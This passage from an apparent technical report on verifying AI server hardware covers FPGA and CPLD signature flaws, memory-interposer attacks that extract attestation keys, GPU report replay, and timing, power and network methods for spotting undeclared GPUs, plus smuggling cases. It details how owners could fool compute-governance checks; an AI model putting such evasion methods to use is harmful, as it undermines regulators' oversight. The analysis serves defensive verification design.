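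Xilinx confirmed the flaw one day after the researchers reported it, and confirmed that it couldn't be patched without changing the silicon. The 7-Series brought in about 35% of the company's revenue at the time, so many products had the flaw. A part built on these chips can't be relied on to reject false bitstreams, so the third grade of evidence is unavailable for it. An external root of trust could still detect a false bitstream in the flash memory, but not one loaded directly through the port.

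Starbleed didn't affect the newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips, but Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *JustSTART*, found a way around these chips' signature check. They found it by fuzzing, which means feeding the chips large numbers of malformed inputs. The *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) from AMD, which by then owned Xilinx, confirms that an attacker could load any bitstream without causing an authentication error. The flaw affects chips that check signatures without also enforcing encryption.

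The remedy is to program a fuse that makes the chip accept only encrypted bitstreams. AMD adds that the key needs no special handling if the bitstream's contents don't have to stay secret. The product's maker has to program this fuse, so two servers with the same FPGA and the same bitstream could differ in whether they accept forged bitstreams. Including the fuse's state in the signed measurements would help a verifier tell them apart.

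Research from 2025 and 2026 has less direct bearing on server boards. *FLARE* (2025) describes an attack on FPGAs shared by several cloud customers, in which one customer interferes while the chip loads part of another configuration. The logic that controls a server's power and resets normally isn't shared this way. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of hardware reverse engineering, finds that academics have paid little attention to extracting bitstreams from devices. Most papers treat extraction as a preliminary step, which involves reading the memory chip or monitoring the wires that lead to it. An inspector could use the same access to compare a server's bitstream with the maker's copy without reverse-engineering either one.

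### Signature checks on CPLD updates

On Supermicro's servers, CPLD updates go through the BMC, which checks their signature and refuses older versions. The company also keeps two backup images for the CPLD. The update check is only as reliable as the BMC. Binarly (2025) bypassed the BMC's own firmware validation but did not establish that anyone has altered a CPLD this way.

If it were possible, the altered logic would remain after the owner reinstalled approved BMC firmware, as a rewritten identity chip would. A CPLD that checked the signature itself would prevent the alteration.

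### Programmable logic as the platform's root of trust

Some server makers use programmable logic to check the firmware of other components. NIST's guidelines, SP 800-193, set out three aims for each device with firmware: protect it from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and restore a good copy. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) announced the final version. Regenscheid's draft of the guidelines lists CPLDs and FPGAs, under the name "glue logic", among 14 kinds of device to consider, because corrupted logic could leave a machine unable to start. The guidelines are mainly about keeping machines working, and a server can meet all three aims without sending signed evidence to an outside party.

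Fox-IT reports that both Intel and Lattice use FPGAs to implement these guidelines. According to *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations*, a separate chip is useful because code inside the processor can protect only a limited part of the machine. Programmable logic suits this job because it can hold the BMC and the CPUs in reset until it has checked their firmware.

Intel's design combines firmware resiliency with ordinary board control. Intel's release notes for a server CPLD list source files for the resiliency functions alongside files whose names suggest they sequence power for the memory, CPUs and power supplies. Later notes also mention pins that detect boards for plug-in drives. One signed hash of this CPLD's bitstream would therefore cover the firmware checks, the power sequence and the presence logic. But a routine fix to the power sequence also changes the root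 of trust, so the verifier needs a new reference value each time.

The same CPLD keeps records that an inspector could use. It counts BMC firmware updates and recoveries, so an increase since the last visit would need an explanation. According to Intel, it also stores a security version number, which was 2 in the debug-signed build of one release and 8 in the production-signed build. But these are plain register values, and a compromised BMC could change them before they reach the inspector.

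### What measures the root of trust

A chip that checks all the others must itself be checked. Kataria and colleagues argue that Cisco's design would probably remain flawed as long as it relied on reprogrammable hardware for an unchangeable starting point. Programmable logic can avoid this problem if a fixed circuit in the same chip verifies the bitstream before it runs, as *BOLT* describes. *JustSTART* shows that a flaw in the fixed circuit can defeat this verification, and the maker can't rewrite that circuit after sale.

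A second chip can also take the measurements. In Oxide's servers, a root of trust hashes the flash memory of the service processor, Oxide's counterpart to the BMC, at each start (Oxide, 2025). If a service processor like this also configured the board's FPGA from its own flash, the hash would cover the bitstream too.

Support for signed bitstreams doesn't establish that a current Lattice, AMD or Altera chip can attest. The security manual for the exact model would have to show that a fixed circuit hashes the active configuration and signs the result together with the verifier's nonce. The server maker would then have to enable the feature and connect the chip to a bus that carries the verifier's requests.

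Reference values would also have to come from a different company than the certificate. Lattice, for example, could certify that a chip is genuine, but the server maker writes the bitstream and knows its correct hash.

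## Laboratory experiments on tapping links and measuring topology

In three experiments in 2025, researchers defeated Intel's and AMD's memory encryption by putting inexpensive circuit boards between server processors and their memory. In two of them, they also extracted keys that sign attestation reports. An owner could use such attacks to falsify evidence about a machine's composition. Other researchers have looked for ways to check a machine without its signed reports, by timing its memory or measuring its power use. These measurements might help a verifier check the machine's composition.

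### Three attacks on encrypted memory

Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt data in a server's memory modules so that someone who taps the wires sees only ciphertext. Each of the three attacks used an interposer, a small board between a memory module and its slot.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Target | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
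| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Claim that failed | Only genuine SGX hardware can sign an SGX report | Nobody outside can read or alter protected memory | Only genuine Intel hardware can sign a report; protected memory stays private |
| Makers' response | Out of scope | Out of scope, no AMD fix planned | Out of scope, no AMD fix planned |

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, which costs under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. They told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with an extracted key could pose as genuine SGX hardware. KU Leuven researchers built Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham. Intel and AMD had used software updates to fix an earlier attack by the same team, but Battering RAM exploits the hardware design.

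All three attacks exploit deterministic memory encryption. As *TEE Anchor* explains, these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext while the key is unchanged, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. SGX for PCs didn't have this weakness, but it covered at most 512 MB of memory, and Intel wanted the server version to cover up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in existing processors, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

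Earlier work had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at about $170,000, so many more attackers could afford it at the new figures. The TEE.fail attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the owner of a governed system already has. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that the attack takes three minutes and that the attacker doesn't need to reconnect the equipment afterwards. An inspector who opens the case and finds no interposer therefore can't conclude that the key is still secret.

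The chip makers say that physical attacks fall outside the protection these technologies offer. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position and lists the affected DDR5 platforms as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6. AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM, and four weeks later it announced the same for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection against such attacks would significantly raise the cost of owning a server.

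NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. But TEE.fail defeated TDX, among other protections. That leaves the physical controls, which the owner usually runs in a governed system.

### A GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues also got a verifier to accept a false claim about composition. They took a valid attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU in one computer and presented it as evidence about a different computer. They also used the extracted Intel key to sign a false report about the virtual machine that was supposedly using the GPU. The verifier accepted both reports, although the workload ran without any protection.

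This is Parno's cuckoo attack, carried out with a current data-centre GPU. The researchers exploited the GPU's report not being tied to a particular virtual machine, and didn't break the GPU's signature or extract its key. The computer making the claim doesn't need to contain a GPU. Goodin lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as having this weakness.

The result also weakens the case for inferring a Protected PCIe server's NVLink settings from the processor's signed measurement of the virtual machine, because an owner who had extracted the processor's key could sign whatever measurement the regulator expected. The experiments covered Intel and AMD processors, so they don't show whether the Grace CPUs in a GB200 rack have a similar flaw.

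As defences, Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that the hardware is in a secure location and accepting only listed processors known to be in such locations. In a governed system, a list of processors would help only if the regulator also controlled access to the machines, or sealed them before the owner could extract the keys.

### What carries over to PCIe and NVLink

The memory attacks show that a small team can cheaply insert its own hardware into a fast server bus and keep the machine running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites more direct evidence for PCIe from two studies, from 2020 and 2021, in which researchers reconstructed deep learning models by reading the traffic on memory and PCIe buses.

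The costs don't carry over directly to PCIe and NVLink, because an extra board is more likely to disturb the signal at higher speeds. DDR5 memory in these servers carries roughly 5 gigabits per second on each data wire, compared with 32 on a PCIe 5.0 lane, and NVLink is faster still. An attacker may be able to slow the link down, as the WireTap team did with the memory bus, but on PCIe a verifier could notice this by checking the link's negotiated speed.

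The difficulty of tapping a link also depends on where its wires run. Memory modules and many PCIe cards plug into slots, where an interposer fits easily. Tapping NVLink in a DGX H100 probably means modifying a circuit board. In a GB200 rack, it might be easier to insert a tap at the connectors or cable cartridges.

IDE doesn't have this cryptographic weakness, because it uses a changing counter so that repeated data encrypts differently each time. But an attacker doesn't need the weakness if the link is unencrypted, as NVLink is in Protected PCIe mode on Hopper GPUs. An owner who only wants to extend a link to another chassis doesn't need to decrypt anything either.

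### Recognising a GPU by its timing

Signals take longer to reach distant parts of a chip than nearby ones, and the pattern of delays depends on the chip's layout. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) use this pattern to check which kind of GPU a cloud customer has rented. Their program needs no administrator rights and no key from NVIDIA.

The program works through the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do its calculations. On each one, it times a chain of memory reads in which every read depends on the previous one, so that the GPU can't overlap them. The result is a table of delays:

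L(s, r) = time for multiprocessor s to read memory region r

To identify the class of GPU, the program spreads 64 targets across the memory and bypasses the caches. It then uses a method from graph theory to divide the SMs into two groups by their delays.

| | V100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of SMs | 80 | 132 | 148 |
| Division found | None | 66 and 66 | 74 and 74 |
| Correlation between the groups' delays | 0.00 | −0.95 | −0.76 |
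| Extra delay for reads across the division | None | 31 cycles | 30 cycles |

The B200 contains two silicon dies in one package. A read took 278 clock cycles within a die and 308 across the boundary, a penalty of 30 cycles or 15.5 nanoseconds. The H200 shows a similar penalty because its cache has two halves, so a verifier couldn't distinguish it from a B200 by the size of the penalty and would have to use the number of SMs and the rest of the pattern. The H100 is harder to distinguish from the H200 because both use the same GPU die, and the verifier would probably also need to measure their memory capacity.

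The program saves a short summary of the measurements, along with hashes of the summary, the program and its settings. Alpay and Alpay call this a topology certificate. "Topology" here means the internal layout of one GPU, so the certificate does not cover NVLink or PCIe connections to other chips.

The measurements were very stable, with a typical variation of 0.09 cycles over six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. Alpay and Alpay also trained a classifier that used only the shape of each SM's delay pattern, and it distinguished this GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 every time. But these are different products with different numbers of SMs, so the test doesn't show how often the program would confuse two GPUs of the same model, which the paper leaves to earlier research. Alpay and Alpay also tested only one V100, one H200 and one B200, too few to give an error rate for recognising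 the class.

The same certificate can include a rough location, based on how quickly the host responds over the internet to computers at known locations. For the B200, measurements from 168 such computers placed the host within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. A separate measurement, which used fewer reference computers, couldn't rule out Reykjavik for a machine said to be in Sofia. Neither measurement can show which rack a GPU is in.

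For a regulator, the main weakness is that the method assumes the numbers come from a real run. The hashes show that nobody has changed the summary since the program produced it, but delay patterns aren't secret, so an owner who had recorded one could submit the same numbers again. Alpay and Alpay's formula for the certificate includes no nonce. A verifier could add one, but would still need evidence that the GPU ran the approved program and that nobody had altered its output. Alpay and Alpay say their guarantee is for cooperative hosts, and recommend ordinary attestation where it is available.

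### Bandwidth and latency between GPUs

Timing might reveal more about wiring if a program on one GPU measured how long it took to access another. The 15.5-nanosecond penalty inside the B200 is close to the 13 nanoseconds that two metres of distance between GPUs would add to a round trip. On the RTX 5090, the variation of 0.09 cycles is only about 0.04 nanoseconds. A GPU's clock may therefore be precise enough to reveal a longer cable if the verifier has a trustworthy baseline for the same path. But traffic between GPUs passes through switches and competes with other traffic, so its timing could vary much more than it does inside one chip.

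A bandwidth test could detect a missing link. If someone disconnected or diverted one of a GPU's eighteen NVLink links in a DGX H100, that GPU should lose about 50 of its 900 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. The test would supplement the lists of neighbours in NVIDIA's attestation claims, which may not change when a single link is lost. But the verifier would need to run its own program on all the GPUs, and an owner could restore the link for the test and divert it again afterwards.

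Congestion may be a sign of an extra GPU. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) concerns timing effects between GPUs that share a host's memory, and earlier researchers have studied similar effects on PCIe. In principle, timing measurements on a declared GPU could show that something else was using a shared path. But an idle GPU causes no congestion, and a busy one might use a path that the declared GPUs don't share.

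*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses timing to estimate how heavily a GPU is being used when neither the host nor the GPU is trusted. Like the topology certificate, the method requires the GPU to run the verifier's tests, so it can't directly measure a GPU that the owner hasn't declared.

### Power and current

An external power meter doesn't rely on the GPU's own reporting. Every operation uses some energy, and the owner can't alter the readings of a meter that the verifier controls. But it is difficult to infer the computation from its energy use.

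Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a meter could miss. Their method assumes that the verifier knows how much work the owner declared, and can confirm that it ran. The owner can do the declared work as cheaply as possible, while the verifier has to allow for the most expensive honest version. The difference is available for hidden work:

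hidden work ≤ ((highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations + overhead margin) / energy per hidden operation

On an A100, each operation in a common 16-bit number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending largely on the numbers being multiplied. Hidden operations in an 8-bit format used as little as 0.51 picojoules each. The overhead margin, which covers differences in idle power, was 41.2 watts.

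The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. With both limits applied, Kimpson and colleagues found that the meter might miss hidden work equal to up to 1.16 times the GPU's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the 8-bit format is faster. This upper limit assumes that the owner achieves every favourable condition at once, but a schedule the researchers constructed still hid work equal to at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. Under the strongest restrictions they considered, which included the verifier repeating the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 0.059 times that capacity.

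An undeclared GPU changes this calculation because it can do hidden work even when the declared A100 is fully occupied, so the limit on free time no longer protects the verifier. The published limits therefore apply to a machine whose components the verifier already knows. The extra GPU would add its own idle power, though, which makes hiding it somewhat harder.

The idle measurements are more relevant to an idle GPU. With no declared work running, the A100 drew between 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after heavy use. If eight GPUs each varied by that much, their total could shift by 266 watts, more than enough to conceal the 63 watts drawn by a cold ninth GPU. An inspector could reduce the variation by letting all the declared GPUs cool before taking a reading. However, these figures come from the GPU's own energy counter, and a meter on the mains cable would also register changes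 in the fans, processors and power supplies.

Measuring the current to one GPU can identify its work more accurately. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports 23.4 hours of current recorded with a probe clamped to the supply of one H200 NVL. A model fitted only to the declared work (answering queries and idling) flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing hidden training. In continuous use, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among queries, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

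This method still needs a probe on every GPU, so the verifier has to know where all the GPUs are. The probe also measures only current that fluctuates at least 34 times a second, so it would miss the steady draw of an idle GPU even if it were on the cable supplying the whole server.

A meter for a whole building avoids the need to find each GPU. Chips training one model together tend to start and finish each step at the same time, which produces a regular rhythm in the building's power use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a method for finding that rhythm in simulated power data. It detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best of eight hiding strategies was to vary the work in each step greatly. Runs hidden this way escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations,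 but the method caught at least 87% of them over a full day.

The building's electricity meter would measure the power used by undeclared GPUs on the same supply as well as by declared ones. It would reveal prohibited training, but not how many GPUs took part or whether the owner had declared them. A test on a real data centre would also have to account for cooling, batteries and several jobs running at once.

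### Network taps

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The paper presents a design and reports no experiment. A device hashes all traffic that passes, and the owner stores the traffic. The verifier later picks hashes at random and asks the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work produced it. If the owner had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

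Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared computing hardware out of scope. Their taps are meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, but the work could still happen inside. They also assume that someone monitors the building for other cables and radio links.

They plan to add taps on the internal network that joins the servers. These could reveal an undeclared server when it exchanges data with the others. The taps would still miss a ninth GPU that communicated only over NVLink inside its own server.

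### Detecting a GPU that stays silent

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that reports about AI training are complete only if the verifier knows which devices are in the cluster. The measurements above help with part of that problem. The table lists what each measurement could plausibly detect, including things the experiments didn't test.

| Measurement | Wrong GPU class or missing link | Extra GPU at work | Extra GPU that stays silent |
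|---|---|---|---|
| Timing a GPU's own memory | Wrong class | No | No |
| Bandwidth and latency between declared GPUs | Missing or longer link | Perhaps, through congestion | No |
| Current probe on a declared GPU | Not tested | No | No |
| Power meter for a server or building | Unlikely | Often, if the work is large or regular | Only if its idle power stands out |
| Taps on outside network links | No | When its results leave | No |

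None of these methods reliably detects a silent GPU. A GPU with its supply switched off draws no power, so an inspector has to look inside the machine to find it.

A silent GPU matters more under a limit on the number of installed chips, which it already breaks, than under a limit on computation, where it does no harm until it starts working. Under a computation limit, a permanent meter could therefore be more useful than a thorough inspection once a year.

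A permanent meter also needs a baseline recorded when no activity or hardware is hidden. In Kimpson's experiment, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold stopped the monitor from detecting one form of hidden training, and it raised no alarm. Similarly, if a ninth GPU is already idling when an inspector first records a server's power, its draw becomes part of the normal reading. The inspector could plug in a known GPU to test whether the meter can detect one more, but would still have to open the case before recording the baseline.

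## Recorded cases of altered or misdescribed servers

Outside the laboratory, people who misled server inspectors have mostly used stickers, replicas and false paperwork. In the best-documented case of altered BMC firmware, from 2021, the attackers used the firmware to destroy data, not to misreport what a server contained.

The evidence for these cases varies in strength. A guilty plea is the strongest evidence. An indictment or criminal complaint contains only allegations, although prosecutors often support them with dates, photographs and messages. The strength of a forensic report depends on who examined the machine and whether others could repeat the work. Companies' statements about their own products are weaker, and a press report based on unnamed sources is weaker still if nobody can present the hardware.

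### Replica servers in a warehouse

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China. The US Department of Justice, in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, describes about $2.5 billion in purchases by a Southeast Asian company that claimed to be the end user. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The export controls at issue cover servers with NVIDIA's H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

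Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers in rented warehouses for Supermicro's compliance staff to inspect. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes.

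According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold as the buyer's orders grew. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants worked to lift the holds, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for the servers.

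Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. His plea makes the overall scheme much harder to dispute, but it doesn't prove every detail in the indictment or bind the other defendants. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which said its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

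A non-working replica can't sign anything, so even basic attestation would have made this deception harder. To use it, the inspector would have had to unpack some servers, power them up and challenge their GPUs. A small random sample would often be enough. If all the servers were replicas, one check would reveal it, and if one in ten were, 22 random checks would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one.

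A better-prepared owner could have built replicas that relayed the challenges to the real servers in China. But a relay over 2,000 km adds at least 13 milliseconds to each response, so even coarse timing might show that the server is in the wrong country.

### NVIDIA boards relabelled as adapters

In a second set of cases, genuine GPUs were given false labels. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) gives a Commerce Department agent's sworn account of events at a warehouse in New Jersey. On 12 May 2025, an undercover agent watched two workers there stick preprinted SANDKYAN labels over the NVIDIA labels on GPU baseboards, the boards that hold a server's GPUs. Investigators could not find a company by that name. One of the workers said the new labels were for "export purposes".

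The next day, agents found that someone had taped over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes. The boxes had new stickers with new serial numbers and QR codes, labelling the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan. A shipping company had been using similar descriptions in export filings since March. In those filings, it stated that the goods needed no licence, left the export classification blank and gave an air freight facility near Toronto as the destination.

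The complaint is against Benlin Yuan, the president of an IT company in Virginia, whom Fox accuses of joining the conspiracy later that month. In a related case, prosecutors charged a man named Gong, who allegedly had his workers relabel GPUs, according to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. A complaint only has to show probable cause, so it is weaker evidence than a plea. The relabelling itself is one of the better-supported facts in these cases because the undercover agent saw it directly.

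The people waiting for the GPUs believed that the undercover agent had stolen the shipment. They agreed to pay $1 million to get it back, but insisted on an inspection first rather than rely on labels. Six inspectors opened every box and checked the contents against an inventory that included 91 H200 baseboards. Their instructions included photographs of the boards with the false labels.

The government seized goods worth about $30.3 million. The 91 H200 baseboards alone held 728 GPUs. Agents listed the part and model of another 23 NVIDIA baseboards as unknown "due to label modifications". Attestation could help in such cases because relabeling a board doesn't change the key or certificate inside its chips. If the 23 boards held Hopper GPUs, powering them up in a suitable server and requesting signed reports should have identified them. NVIDIA doesn't advertise attestation for the older A100,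 which was also in the shipment, but ordinary software could still have read the GPU's model name.

Yuan allegedly told an employee not to put false labels on a separate batch of GPUs because the labels would look suspicious. The employee removed the NVIDIA labels and left the GPUs unlabelled.

### False buyers and destinations

In other cases, the alleged falsehood concerns only the buyer or the destination. In October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. In the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), a prosecutor says the scheme used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the servers allegedly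 went through Malaysia and Singapore, with documents that named permitted end users. One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million.

The Daily Signal describes a complaint against three people who allegedly used the names of Thai companies to order 750 servers, 600 of which contained restricted chips, for about $170 million. The purchases appeared to have fallen through by February 2024, and NVIDIA and Supermicro had alerted investigators. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in a Tampa case allege the GPU buyer was a property company that had never completed a property deal.

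In a similar case, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly helping to forge documents for exports of AI servers to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. EconoTimes reports that 74 of 130 servers, all B300 models, allegedly reached China.

A signed firmware report wouldn't have exposed the false documents in these cases. The servers were presumably genuine and unmodified, so they would have passed attestation whether they were in California, Malaysia or China. To detect the diversion, a verifier would have needed regular contact with each machine after delivery or evidence of its location.

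### The iLOBleed implant

In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported malware it called iLOBleed in the firmware of iLO 4, the BMC in older HPE servers. Attackers had used it since 2020, according to Security Affairs' *New iLOBleed Rootkit, the first time ever that malware targets iLO firmware*. Amnpardaz knew of no earlier report of real-world malware in iLO firmware. The malware survived reinstallation of the server's operating system because it was in the BMC.

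Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* explains that the malware also blocked each attempt to update the BMC and then reported that the update had succeeded. An administrator would have seen a new version number while the altered firmware kept running. BMCs have therefore reported false version numbers on real servers, not only in experiments. An external root of trust could have exposed the alteration.

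The attackers apparently wanted to sabotage the server. Amnpardaz explained in The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* that they set the malware to wipe the disks repeatedly, so that a reinstalled system would also lose its data. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the attackers falsified the server's list of parts, although control of the BMC might have allowed them to.

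HPE published an advisory about the malware, which makes the finding more credible than Amnpardaz's word alone. But SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* reports that the victims were known only to be organisations in Iran, and the attackers remain unidentified. Amnpardaz also has a commercial interest, since Padvish's *What is iLO?* advertises the company's service for finding and removing such malware.

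HPE's and Amnpardaz's accounts conflict on whether patching was enough to protect servers. HPE (2022) traced the malware to a flaw that it had patched in 2017 and listed the newer iLO 5 as unaffected. An Amnpardaz employee replied in HPE Community's *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022) that the attacks had also reached fully patched servers, including some from the newer generation. The employee agreed that the persistent malware had turned up only in iLO 4.

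Amnpardaz recommended checking iLO's user interface, which looked different on an infected server. It also warned that the attackers might remove this clue in future, SecurityWeek reported. An implant that copied the interface accurately and did not wipe disks might have escaped notice for much longer.

CISA's 2025 listing of the MegaRAC login flaw is the clearest later sign of attacks on BMCs. It is official evidence of unauthorised access, but much weaker evidence of altered firmware, because it doesn't describe an implant.

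### The dispute over chips on Supermicro boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *The Big Hack* that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards at subcontractors' factories. The boards had allegedly reached almost 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon. According to the report, the chips gave attackers a way into the servers through the BMC. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources in government and industry.

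Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies' statements, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the same of Apple's and Amazon's assessments. Supermicro later said that an outside investigator had tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021.

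Neither account came with a board that independent experts could examine. Physical evidence would be unusually persuasive because an added chip should be visible under a microscope or on an X-ray, and other laboratories could repeat the examination. The denials can't rule out an altered board that nobody tested, but the lack of even one example after such a public search counts against a campaign on the scale Bloomberg described. The story remains a disputed press claim and gives little support for assuming that AI servers contain such chips.

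If someone did add such a chip, it would be missing from every inventory, so an inspector would need to compare the board with the maker's design.

### Counterfeit parts

Court papers and forensic reports contain little about counterfeit parts inside working AI servers. The replicas in the Supermicro-linked case were imitation AI hardware meant to fool inspectors, not to run in a data centre.

The forensic evidence is better for ordinary network equipment. In 2020, the security company F-Secure took apart two counterfeit Cisco Catalyst switches that had stopped working after a software update. Both had circuitry that bypassed checks on their startup software. F-Secure found no backdoor and concluded that the counterfeiters probably wanted to make money. The switches show that a copied part can work well enough to go unnoticed in normal use, and that a check on startup software doesn't necessarily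 prove the hardware is genuine. A certificate for a key inside the original chip would have been harder to imitate.

### Cheaper methods than altered firmware

| Case | What someone was led to believe | Method | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro-linked diversion | The purchased servers are in this warehouse | Replicas, moved stickers, false leases | One guilty plea; many details are still allegations |
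| SANDKYAN labels | The boxes contain adapters | Labels and export filings | Sworn complaint and an undercover agent's observations |
| False buyers | The servers will stay in a permitted country | Documents | Indictments and a complaint |
| iLOBleed | The BMC has new, genuine firmware | Altered firmware | Finder's forensic report and an HPE advisory |
| Supermicro chips | The board contains only the chips in its design | Added hardware | Disputed press report |
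| Counterfeit Cisco switches | The switch is genuine | Copied hardware | F-Secure's forensic report |

The export cases suggest that smugglers left firmware alone because inspectors counted boxes and read serial numbers, so a sticker was enough to deceive them. Altering a retimer or CPLD would have cost more and would not have changed what the inspectors saw.

This gives a regulator a reason to start with the problems that are cheap to fix. Random checks of powered-up machines, certificates matched to sales records and independent auditors would address more of the known deceptions than a new root of trust for every retimer. Cheaters currently favor labels because of how inspections are done now, but this may change once inspectors rely on signed reports. An owner who wants to cheat would then have to defeat those reports or use the parts they don't cover.

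The motive would also change. A smuggler wants to move a server unnoticed and usually has no need to misstate how many GPUs it contains or how they are connected, but the owner of a governed system might gain from doing so. There will be few opportunities to catch anyone breaking limits on composition until enforceable limits are common.

### What an absence of cases can prove

The lack of a public case involving altered retimers, CPLDs or PCIe switches in AI servers is evidence against such tampering only to the extent that someone would have found it. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If d is the chance that existing checks would have exposed the tampering and led to a public report, then hearing nothing changes the odds as follows:

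new odds of tampering = old odds × (1 − d)

This assumes there are no false reports. If d, the share of such tampering that would come to light, is 5%, the absence of reports lowers the odds of tampering by only 5%, whereas if d is 50%, it halves them. For a part that can't sign a measurement and whose firmware nobody reads independently, d is probably small.

The absence of known cases is better evidence against large-scale tampering than against a few alterations. If 100 altered servers each had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that none would be discovered is about 0.6%. In practice the chances aren't fully independent, because a method that hides one alteration well may hide them all. The absence of known cases therefore makes widespread, careless tampering unlikely, but a few careful alterations could easily remain undiscovered.

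The known cases were also discovered in ways that wouldn't help much in detecting an altered retimer. Companies reported suspicious orders, a warehouse operator talked to investigators, and cameras filmed people handling stickers. The Cisco counterfeits failed after an update. Someone who altered a retimer's firmware over the management bus would leave no stickers or unusual shipments, and the server might keep working normally. To learn whether this happens, inspectors would have to read the firmware of randomly chosen parts with their own equipment and publish how many they checked, including the ones that matched.

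## Policy designs that limit interconnect, and what rewiring would do to them

Several policy proposals would limit how fast AI chips can exchange data, which would give owners a reason to misstate how their chips are connected. Customers could still run AI models on a small group of chips, called a pod, but combining many pods for a large training run would be impractical.

### Why training needs fast links

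Developers train the most advanced models on very large clusters, sometimes with more than 100,000 H100s. A common way to share the work is data parallelism, in which every pod holds a complete copy of the model and processes different data. After each step, each pod has a gradient, a list of numbers indicating how each of the model's parameters should change. The pods have to average their gradients before the next step, or their copies of the model will diverge.

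Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a simple rule for the traffic this creates. Each pod sends its own gradients and receives the average, so it moves at least twice their size:

traffic per step = 2 × number of parameters × bytes per parameter

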